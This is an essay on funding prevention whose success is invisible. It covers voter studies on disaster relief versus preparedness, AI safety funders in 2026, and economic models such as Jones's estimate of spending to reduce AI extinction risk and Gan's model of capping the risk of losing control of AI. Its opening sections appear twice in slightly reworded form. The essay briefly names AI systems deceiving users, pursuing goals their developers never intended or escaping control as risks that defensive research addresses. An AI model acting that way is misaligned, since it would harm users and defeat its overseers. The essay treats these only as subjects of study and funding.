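# How to fund safety work whose success is a harm that never happens

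## Why prevention is hard to pay for

Defensive work is research, tools or services meant to prevent a harm or limit its damage. For example, a programmer patches a security hole in a water utility's software before an attacker finds it, or a public health laboratory tests sewage for new pathogens to catch an outbreak while only a few people are ill. Defensive work also includes research on whether an AI system deceives its users or pursues goals its developers never intended, and on how to prevent this. Some funders already pay for all of this under one heading. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the AI company OpenAI, has an "AI resilience" programme led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. His *Resilience in the age of AI* lists engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people among the programme's first areas.

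Governments, charities and companies find preventive work hard to budget for, mainly because success leaves no visible result. If a water utility patches its software and nobody breaks in that year, the patch may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have targeted the utility. The utility's records look the same in both cases, so it is very hard to tell afterwards whether the patch prevented anything.

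A decade without harm can be weak evidence about whether a prevention programme works. Suppose people fear a harm that they think has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, and they pay for a programme meant to halve that chance. Ten years pass without the harm. The chance of this was about 90 percent if the programme works as intended, about 82 percent if the danger is real but the programme is useless, and 100 percent if the danger was imaginary. Someone who began by thinking these three possibilities equally likely should now put them at 33, 30 and 37 percent. The probabilities have barely moved, and the change slightly favours the view that the money was wasted.

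### Some vocabulary

Funders have a few standard ideas for reasoning about prevention, and a river town considering a dam can illustrate most of them. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) presented 2,618 Americans with such a case, in which the river floods about once every ten years and a dam would cut the damage from a flood by about $20 million.

- *Baseline risk* is the probability of the harm over a stated period if the work is not done. For this town, the baseline risk of a flood is about 10 percent a year.
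- The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the funding, including whether someone else would have paid. A charity that pays for the dam has achieved little if the state government was about to build it anyway.
- *Expected value* is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10 percent chance of saving $20 million and a 90 percent chance of saving nothing come to $2 million a year.
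- A *portfolio* is a set of projects chosen and judged together, so that a few successes can pay for many failures. A funder who backs twenty candidate vaccines may need only one of them to work.
- *Correlated failure* means several projects failing together because they share an assumption, a method or a source of money. If all twenty vaccines target the same part of a virus, one mutation can defeat the lot.

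### Three causes of underfunding

Defensive work is hard to charge for. A laboratory that monitors a city's sewage protects every resident and cannot exclude those who refuse to pay. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and markets tend to supply too little of it. IFP, an American think tank, applies this point to AI companies in the foreword to its Launch Sequence, a collection of project proposals. The companies have some incentive to prevent misuse of their models, but in the worst case it is tiny compared with the risk to everyone else.

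Prevention is harder to fund in some cases than in others. A bank that makes its own software more secure keeps much of the benefit, so it will often pay for the work itself. Zaremba expects the OpenAI Foundation to concentrate its cybersecurity money on important organisations with fewer resources, since large companies can spend heavily on their own security.

Prevention is also hard to pay for because payers cannot see what they bought. A family that receives a relief cheque after a flood can count the money, but a family whose street stayed dry because of a levee would have to imagine the flood to know what the levee was worth. To test how much this ignorance matters, Bechtel and Mannino gave randomly chosen survey respondents different information about the effectiveness and cost of prevention. Both kinds of information moved support in the expected direction, and by similar amounts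 among supporters of different parties. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference, whether the researchers relied on people's own accounts or on geographic records of damage. More patient respondents favoured preparedness more. The respondents were not spending real money, but the results suggest that evidence of what prevention achieves can persuade people who have never seen a flood, and that seeing one does not replace that evidence.

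Finally, credit tends to go to those who respond to disasters, since preventive maintenance rarely makes the news. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) describes Project Impact, an American programme through which the federal disaster agency, FEMA, gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters. People credited it with helping to limit the damage from an earthquake in the Puget Sound area in February 2001. The Bush administration cancelled the programme on the day of the earthquake.

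Disasters bring money for prevention, but only for a while. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, so concern probably fell less than these figures suggest, but the difference in questions is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

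### Relief, preparedness and American elections

Healy and Malhotra's main contribution is measuring how voters treat spending on disaster relief and on preparedness. They combined county-level results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal spending and of damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and other natural events. They counted payments to farmers for lost crops as relief, for example, and flood control and earthquake planning as preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while natural disasters did about $16.5 billion of damage a year to property and crops. In the three years before the 1988 election the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for each dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent about 5 cents, even counting large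 new grants to fire departments that had more to do with terrorism.

They then compared each county with itself across elections, adjusting for national swings and for the damage the county had suffered. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. They detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending. Their estimate of its effect was slightly below zero, and the margin of error excludes an effect close to that of relief.

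Relief payments to individuals won votes, while relief grants to state and local governments for work such as clearing debris did not. This fits the idea that people reward money they receive themselves. Healy and Malhotra could not test the idea properly on preparedness, because only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals. Other explanations for why voters ignore preparedness had less support. Voters ignored projects that began and ended within one presidential term just as they ignored longer ones, so the problem is probably not only that the benefits arrive after the president has left office. Large projects won no more votes than small ones.

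Healy and Malhotra estimated how much the neglected preparedness spending reduced later damage. Each 1 percent of extra spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.105 percent less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so the reduction was about $49.4 million. The extra 1 percent of spending was about $6.7 million, which gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar within a single cycle. Because flood defences last longer than one four-year cycle, Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later cycles, reduced by 4 percent a year for interest and 6 percent a year for wear, for a total of about $15 per dollar.

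Other writers often quote this figure, usually without mentioning its limits. It is an average over the projects that the government chose to fund. If officials fund the most urgent projects first, as Healy and Malhotra think likely, the next dollar will prevent less damage than the average one did. The standard error they report for the damage estimate implies a 95 percent range of roughly $3 to $27. Counties that received money may also have differed from the rest in ways that the statistical controls missed. The figure covers only property and crops, so any lives saved would be an additional benefit. Even the low end of the range is well above a dollar saved per dollar spent, which is enough for the argument about voters.

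A March 2026 news release from Georgia Tech, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, gives a similar figure from the US Chamber of Commerce, $13 saved per dollar, but mainly publicises a study that disputes Healy and Malhotra's conclusion about voters. For that study, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and, to check that the Covid pandemic had not distorted the answers, another 2,104 in 2023. They explained the difference between prevention and relief, warned that more spending might mean higher taxes, and asked which the government should put first. Sixty-nine percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. The preference was only a little weaker after respondents read arguments for the other side. Before the distinction was mentioned, 30 percent brought up prevention when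 writing about disaster spending in their own words, and 33 percent brought up relief.

Gilens and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine a governor running for re-election who had, or had not, raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The researchers then looked at real votes and found twelve state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with disaster preparedness. Legislatures had put eleven of these to voters as referendums at general elections, and 82 percent of those passed, compared with 75 percent of all such referendums over a similar period.

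The ballot evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Nine of eleven measures passed, when about eight would be expected to pass at the usual rate. Some of the votes followed a recent disaster, when support for prevention is probably at its highest. California's Proposition 1E, a $4.1 billion flood-control bond that passed in 2006 with 64 percent of the vote, appears in both studies. Gilens and colleagues use it to show that people vote as they tell pollsters they will, since a poll two weeks earlier had found about 60 percent in favour. Healy and Malhotra use it to show that voters needed Katrina to make the danger vivid, and the official ballot argument for the measure did mention Katrina. Both readings seem right.

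## Why prevention is hard to pay for

Defensive work is research, tools or services meant to prevent a harm or limit its damage. Examples include patching a security hole in a water utility's software before an attacker finds it, and testing sewage for new pathogens to catch an outbreak while only a few people are ill. Research into whether an AI system deceives its users or pursues goals its developers never intended, and into how to prevent this, is also defensive work. Some funders already pay for all of this under one heading. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has an "AI resilience" programme under the company's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. His *Resilience in the age of AI* lists engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people among the programme's first areas.

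Governments, charities and companies find prevention hard to budget for, mainly because there is nothing to see when it succeeds. If a water utility patches its software and nobody breaks in that year, the patch may have stopped an attack, or no attacker may have targeted the utility. The utility's records look the same in both cases, so it is very hard to tell afterwards whether the patch prevented anything.

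A long period without harm can be weak evidence that a prevention programme works. Suppose people think a harm has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, and they pay for a programme that should halve that chance. Ten years pass without the harm. The chance of that was about 90 percent if the programme works as intended, about 82 percent if it is useless, and 100 percent if the danger was imaginary. Someone who began by thinking these three possibilities equally likely should now put them at 33, 30 and 37 percent. This person's beliefs have barely changed, and the small shift is towards the danger having been imaginary, which would mean the money was wasted.

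### Some vocabulary

Funders have a few standard ideas for reasoning about prevention, and a river town considering a dam can illustrate most of them. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) presented 2,618 Americans with such a case, in which the river floods about once every ten years and a dam would cut the damage from a flood by about $20 million.

- *Baseline risk* is the probability of the harm over a stated period if nobody does the work. For this town, the baseline risk of a flood is about 10 percent a year.
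- The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the funding, including whether someone else would have paid. A charity that pays for the dam has achieved little if the state government was about to build it anyway.
- *Expected value* is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10 percent chance of saving $20 million and a 90 percent chance of saving nothing come to $2 million a year.
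- A *portfolio* is a set of projects that a funder chooses and judges together, so that a few successes can pay for many failures. A funder who backs twenty candidate vaccines may need only one of them to work.
- *Correlated failure* means several projects failing together because they share an assumption, a method or a source of money. If all twenty vaccines target the same part of a virus, one mutation can defeat the lot.

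### Three causes of underfunding

Defensive work is hard to fund because nobody can easily charge the people it protects. A laboratory that monitors a city's sewage protects every resident and can't exclude those who would refuse to pay. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and markets tend to supply too little of it. IFP, an American think tank, applies similar reasoning to AI companies in the foreword to its Launch Sequence, a collection of project proposals. It argues that the companies have some incentive to prevent misuse of their models, but that in the worst case this incentive is tiny compared with the risk to everyone else.

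The problem is less severe for some organisations. A bank that hardens its own software keeps much of the benefit and will often pay without outside help. Zaremba expects the OpenAI Foundation to direct significant cybersecurity funding to important organisations with fewer resources, since many large companies can spend heavily on their own security.

Payers also cannot see what they bought. A family can count the money in a relief cheque after a flood, but if a levee keeps its street dry, it has to imagine the flood to know what the levee was worth. In a survey, Bechtel and Mannino gave randomly chosen respondents different information about the effectiveness and cost of prevention. Both kinds of information moved support in the expected direction, and by similar amounts among supporters of different parties. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference, whether the researchers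 relied on people's own accounts or on geographic records of damage. Respondents did not have to pay for the prevention they supported, but the results suggest that evidence of what prevention achieves persuades people more than experience of the harm does.

Credit tends to go to those who respond to disasters, because rescue makes news and maintenance rarely does. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) describes Project Impact, an American programme under which the federal disaster agency, FEMA, gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters. People credited it with helping to limit the damage from an earthquake that struck the Puget Sound area in February 2001. The Bush administration cancelled the programme on the day of the earthquake.

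Disasters bring money for prevention, but only for a while. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978. It moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, but Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, which probably exaggerates the drop but is unlikely to explain all of it.

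### Relief, preparedness and American elections

Healy and Malhotra measured how voters respond to federal spending on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They combined, county by county, the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending records and a database of damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and other natural events. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while natural disasters did about $16.5 billion of damage a year to property and crops. Preparedness spending fell from 28 cents per dollar of relief in the three years before the 1988 election to about 5 cents before the 2004 election, even counting large new grants to fire departments that had more to do with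 terrorism than with natural disasters.

They then compared each county with itself across elections, allowing for national swings and for the damage the county had suffered. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. They detected no gain from preparedness spending. Their estimate for it was slightly below zero, and the margin of error excludes an effect close to that of relief.

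Relief payments to individuals won votes, but relief grants to state and local governments for work such as clearing debris did not. This fits the idea that people reward benefits they receive directly. Healy and Malhotra could not test the idea properly on preparedness, because only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals. Other explanations had less support. Voters ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term just as they ignored longer ones, so benefits arriving after a president has left office are probably not the whole explanation. Large projects won no more votes than small ones.

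Healy and Malhotra estimated the effect of this neglected spending on later damage. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.105 percent less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so that reduction comes to about $49.4 million, while 1 percent of the preparedness spending was about $6.7 million. That is $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar within a single cycle. Flood defences last longer than four years, so Healy and Malhotra also counted savings from later cycles, reduced by 4 percent a year for interest and 6 percent a year for wear, which brought the total to about $15 per dollar.

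That figure is an average over the projects the government chose to fund. If officials fund the most urgent projects first, as Healy and Malhotra think likely, the next dollar will prevent less damage than the average one did. The standard error they report for the damage estimate implies a 95 percent range of roughly $3 to $27. Counties that received money may also have differed from the rest in ways that the statistical controls missed. However, the figure covers only property and crops, so it would understate the benefit if the spending also saved lives. The argument about voters holds as long as prevention returns more than a dollar per dollar spent, and even the low end of the range is well above that.

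Georgia Tech's March 2026 news release, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, contains a similar figure from the US Chamber of Commerce, $13 saved per dollar, but its main purpose was to publicise a study that disputes Healy and Malhotra's conclusion about voters. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, partly to check that the Covid pandemic had not distorted the first answers. They explained the difference between prevention and relief, warned that more spending might mean higher taxes, and asked which the government should put first. Prevention was chosen by 69 percent and relief by 20 percent. In a separate test, respondents rated how far they agreed with putting each kind of spending first, on a scale from 0 to 1. Prevention averaged 0.80 and relief 0.61 among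 those who had read only the arguments for the kind of spending being rated. Among those who had read the arguments for both, the averages were 0.72 and 0.55. When respondents wrote about disaster spending in their own words, before the distinction had been mentioned, 30 percent brought up prevention and 33 percent brought up relief.

Gilens and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine a governor running for re-election who had, or had not, raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. They then looked at real votes and found twelve state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with disaster preparedness. Legislatures had put eleven of these to voters as referendums at general elections, and 82 percent of the eleven passed, compared with 75 percent of all such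 referendums over a similar period.

The ballot evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Nine of eleven measures passed, about one more than expected at the usual rate, and some of the votes followed a recent disaster. Both studies discuss California's Proposition 1E, a $4.1 billion bond issue for flood control that passed in 2006 with 64 percent of the vote, and their interpretations could easily both be right. Gilens and colleagues use it to show that people vote as they tell pollsters they will, since a poll two weeks earlier had found about 60 percent in favour. Healy and Malhotra use it to show that voters needed Katrina to make the danger vivid, and the official ballot argument did invoke Katrina.

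Healy and Malhotra studied actual spending and election results, so they can show that presidents gained no votes from spending on preparedness. They cannot show why, because county vote totals do not show what voters knew or wanted. Gilens and colleagues can show what people prefer once a researcher has laid out the choice, and that people would reward a politician whose spending they knew about. They have no evidence that voters do so in an actual race between candidates. The Georgia Tech release goes too far in claiming that Americans act on their opinions by voting for candidates who favour prevention. The real votes in the study were all on ballot measures, and the governor was hypothetical. The samples were also not random draws from the population, though the researchers weighted them.

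The two sets of results are consistent if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it, the explanation Gilens and colleagues lean towards. Healy and Malhotra could not test this because they had no measure of news coverage. They did find that the Democrats, who held the presidency while Project Impact ran, gained 1.9 points more between 1996 and 2000 in counties with the programme than elsewhere. They call this only suggestive, since those counties may have differed in other ways. Politicians may also misread the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically believe voters care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Better information might not be enough, however. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*,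 built a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational and know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but re-elect them at very high rates anyway because they cannot be sure of politicians' motives.

### Who pays for AI-related defensive work in 2026

Outside the AI companies, which also fund safety work on their own models, a few large philanthropies provide most of the publicly visible money. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and is now giving substantially more, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, according to Zaremba. The Foundation's total budget is much larger, but it also covers work other than safety. In March it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over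 the following year across life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. By December it had approved commitments of that size and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, which also put its holdings, mostly a stake in OpenAI, at about $167 billion. Its grants include more than $125 million for health datasets, announced in Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026), and $50 million for 163 community nonprofits. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) has promised $100 million over five years for security work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Governments provide less. The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million, and part of that comes from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million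 to independent AI alignment research fund*. The AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies and several philanthropies set up in 2023, has just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Coefficient Giving's 2024 figure, the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants and one year of Hewlett's money add up to a little over $300 million, but this is only a rough guide to scale because it mixes different years and includes some work that is only loosely defensive.

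## How much a prevented harm is worth

Before comparing projects, a funder can work out the most it should spend on one danger. The usual calculation multiplies three numbers:

value of the work = baseline risk × loss × share of the risk removed

Suppose a city has a 2 percent chance each year of a cyberattack that would cost it $500 million. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, so a defence that halves the risk is worth $5 million a year, which is the most the city should spend on it. If the city can get the same protection for $1 million, it should spend $1 million, and add more only while each extra dollar prevents at least a dollar of expected loss. The limit also depends on whose losses count, so a company that counts only its own will set a much lower limit than a government that counts everyone's.

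### Where the numbers come from

Records give a usable baseline risk for common harms such as floods. For rarer ones, market prices can help. In 2009, the median premium for insuring a $303 million property against terrorism was $9,541 a year (Mueller and Stewart 2011, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*). Insurers apparently put the chance of an attack on such a property below 1 in 30,000 a year. The premium may understate the danger, because the US government was then backing insurers against terrorism losses. For harms that have never happened, funders have to rely on models, near misses and expert opinion.

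Accountants can estimate the loss from damaged property and lost output. To put a price on deaths, governments use the "value of a statistical life". Researchers ask people what they would pay for a small cut in their risk of dying, or look at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them receive $10 million in total for one expected death, and the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

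Valuing lives by what people will pay for safety can make poor people's lives count for less than rich people's, because poor people can afford to pay less. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency for valuing lives this way without adjusting for income. The problem is smaller when a government applies one average figure to all its citizens, but it returns when a funder compares programmes in different countries.

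The share of the risk that the work removes is the hardest number to find. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed AI risks with and without pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) at 17 percent without such efforts and 9 percent with them. For dangerous capabilities, the chance fell from 22 to 12 percent. The experts apparently think these efforts would remove roughly half of each risk. But the estimates aren't tied to a specific amount of spending, so a funder can't learn from them what the next $10 million would achieve.

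### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates the value of reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger falls somewhere in the next 20 years, the country could spread the cost over that time, at about 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones counts only people alive today. His 1 percent risk is also lower than the median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which was 5 or 10 percent depending on the wording.

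The 5 percent figure assumes that money can remove the whole risk, so Jones builds a model that drops this assumption. In the model, people live through a period of ten years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or does not. Every dollar they spend on reducing the risk is a dollar they can't spend on themselves. The best budget is the one at which the last dollar of safety spending is worth exactly as much as the last dollar of ordinary consumption. This leads to a simple equation:

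safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones first assumes low values: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent, and a life worth 180 times a year's consumption (roughly $10 million divided by $56,000). Multiplying them gives 1.8 percent, so a budget of nearly 2 percent of GDP could be justified even if spending does little to reduce the risk.

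For the full model Jones needs two assumptions about what money can do. In the baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. In other words, the entire output of the United States for a year would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. This sounds like a poor return, yet the best budget in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

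| Change from the baseline case | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk without spending is 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent | 8.3 |
| Money can remove at most 20 percent of the risk instead of 50 percent | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent | 7.2 |
| The danger arrives in 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2 |
| The welfare of one future generation also counts | 29.5 |

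Jones then ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges, such as a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When Jones raised the maximum risk from 2 to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 13 percent.

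The zeros occur when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it, and they aren't far from the baseline case. If money can remove 20 percent of the risk, the table gives a budget of 5.9 percent of GDP, but if it can remove only 10 percent, the budget is zero. The drop is this sharp partly because the model assumes the first dollar is only slightly more effective than the next. Real programmes usually include a few cheap measures that work far better than the rest. In a study of shopping centres that Mueller and Stewart cite in a later paper, encouraging people to report suspicious packages was the cheapest measure and cut the risk of terrorism by 60 percent, while costly bag searches at the entrances cut it by 15 percent. So a zero in Jones's model is an argument against a huge programme, but a small one could still be worth paying for.

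A government has to choose one budget without knowing which of Jones's 10 million cases it is in, and the best single budget differs slightly from the average of the best budgets for each case. Solving Jones's equation once, over the same ranges of assumptions, gives a budget of roughly 10 percent of GDP. So if those ranges are reasonable, the possibility that safety spending is useless doesn't cancel the case for it.

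Jones's averages may be unreliable. Jones chose the ranges for what spending achieves because they seemed plausible and cover most possibilities, without data to support them. In slides from August 2025, Jones described the basic calculation as "incomplete" until someone specifies how effective mitigation is. The slides also conclude that spending $100 billion a year, or a third of 1 percent of GDP, is easy to justify, and that conclusion is safer to rely on than the averages.

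Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP, mostly by limiting economic activity, in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of people. If the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. The comparison is good evidence that a rich country will give up a lot to avoid a small risk of death, but it is a poor guide to an AI budget. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. People also knew that staying away from others would reduce infection, while nobody has an equally dependable way to turn money into safer AI.

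### Whether money can remove the risk

The value of removing a risk is not evidence that anyone can remove it. A cure for ageing would be worth a fortune, but that doesn't make every laboratory that promises one a good investment. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of AI safety research removes, and shows how much can depend on that amount.

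Gan models a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI while delaying AI development by no more than a year. The scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without safety research, the most capable model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research has to halve the risk nearly six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's computing power, the work takes about 17 months, which fits within the 30 months the regulator allows for development. If research is half as productive, the work takes about 34 months and the regulator can't meet both limits. Whether the same resources are enough therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

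One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Publicly reported philanthropic funding comes to a little over $300 million, about a thousandth of that. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even counting what AI companies spend on the safety of their own models, today's funders are probably far below the ceiling Jones's results imply. Their problem is finding work that reduces the risk, and Jones's model doesn't identify which work does.

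### Break-even analysis

A funder who doesn't know how much risk a programme removes can still calculate how much it would have to remove to justify its cost. Economists call this break-even analysis. A programme that costs $50 million a year and protects against a $20 billion loss has to cut the yearly probability of that loss by 0.25 percentage points, because 0.25 percent of $20 billion is $50 million.

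The funder then only has to judge whether a cut of that size is plausible. If the baseline risk is 1 percent a year, the programme must remove a quarter of it, which a good programme might do. If the baseline risk is 0.1 percent, the programme costs more than it saves even if it removes the risk completely.

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart used this method on American counterterrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, annual spending on domestic security rose by about $75 billion, including intelligence and the cost to states and cities. In 2011 Mueller and Stewart assumed that earlier measures and a more watchful public had already removed 50 percent of the risk, and that the new money removed another 45 percent. They considered this generous to the new spending. Dividing $75 billion by 45 percent of the loss from one attack gives the number of attacks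 that would have to be on the way each year, without any of this protection, for the money to be well spent:

| Loss from one attack | Attacks needed for the spending to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $5 billion, an upper estimate for the 2005 London bombings | 33 a year |
| $200 billion, the estimate for 11 September | 5 every 6 years |
| $1 trillion, a nuclear bomb in a port | 1 every 6 years |
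| $5 trillion, a nuclear bomb in central New York | 1 every 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart thought an attack costing around $100 million was the most likely kind, and few people would believe that the United States faced more than four of those a day. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), they compared these numbers with the record since September 2001, counting 54 cases in which Islamist terrorists had planned or carried out violence in the United States, and 19 deaths. Most of the plots were small or far beyond the plotters' abilities.

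Mueller and Stewart did not reject every programme. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If that work removed 90 percent of the risk, it would break even by preventing one attack on the scale of 11 September every 60 years, or about six attacks like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing every year. They leave readers to decide whether this is plausible. They criticise air marshals and full-body scanners much more strongly, which together cost nearly as much as the FBI's work and, by their estimate, reduced the risk by a negligible amount. Comparing individual programmes this way is more useful to a funder than a verdict on total spending.

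Critics can object that attacks were rare because the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart reply that there were also few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were in place, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The bottom rows of the table are a more serious problem for them. Someone who thinks that without the spending terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb in New York once every 30 years should approve of the whole $75 billion, and the record of small attacks is little evidence of how likely this is. Mueller and Stewart have a good answer, which is that a government with that fear should spend the money on stopping nuclear terrorism, and most of the new security spending went to other things.

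Break-even analysis helped here because the required number of attacks was high enough for people to judge whether it was plausible. For extinction from AI, the required reduction in risk is tiny. At $10 million a life, 330 million American lives are worth $3,300 trillion, so a $300 million programme breaks even if it cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 11 million. No one can tell a programme that does this from one that does nothing or one that slightly raises the risk. The calculation supports spending on the problem, but it is nearly useless for choosing what to fund.

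### Valuing several dangers at once

A government faces pandemics, wars and climate disasters as well as AI, and it can't just calculate a spending ceiling for each and add them up. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show why in *Averting Catastrophes*, using an example in which two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless a country prevents them, and each would halve its consumption. Under a standard assumption about how much people dislike being poorer, the country would give up 40 percent of its consumption, now and at that date, to prevent only one. It would give up 60 percent to prevent both, less than the 80 percent that adding the two ceilings gives.

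Suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Each project is worthwhile on its own, because its benefit of 40 percent exceeds its cost. But once the country has committed to the first, the second is worth only 33 percent of what it has left, because people who have already given up so much feel each further sacrifice more. The country should therefore prevent exactly one. Preventing both is still better than preventing neither, so a government that looked only at the combined costs and benefits would also wrongly prevent both.

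Preventing one danger can also be worth more when there are others. The country would pay 33 percent to prevent one of these two catastrophes if it were the only one, and 40 percent if the other were also coming. People facing both expect to be poorer, so they place more value on what they would have left.

Martin and Pindyck tried the method on seven dangers, with rough estimates of how often each would happen, how much damage it would do and what prevention would cost. The amounts society would pay to remove each danger alone add up to about 46 percent of consumption, but it would pay only 34 percent to remove all seven together. With moderate aversion to risk, the best policy is to prevent a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, and to accept the risk of earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With stronger aversion, the best policy also prevents the climate catastrophe,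 but no longer prevents bioterrorism or storms. Each rejected project has benefits greater than its costs when considered alone. Martin and Pindyck call the numbers speculative, so the results should not be read as a list of priorities.

Budgets for different dangers can be calculated separately when the programmes are small, because a $50 million programme doesn't change how rich a country is. This may not work for budgets as large as Jones's. A country that spent 15.8 percent of its GDP on AI safety would have less to spend on preventing pandemics, and the separately calculated budgets could easily add up to more than it can afford.

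### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis and catastrophes

Some philosophers argue for spending heavily to prevent extinction because extinction would stop an enormous number of future people from existing. Shulman and Thornley think governments don't need this argument, which many voters would reject. They try to show that the cost-benefit tests American agencies already apply to roads and pollution would justify much more spending than there is now.

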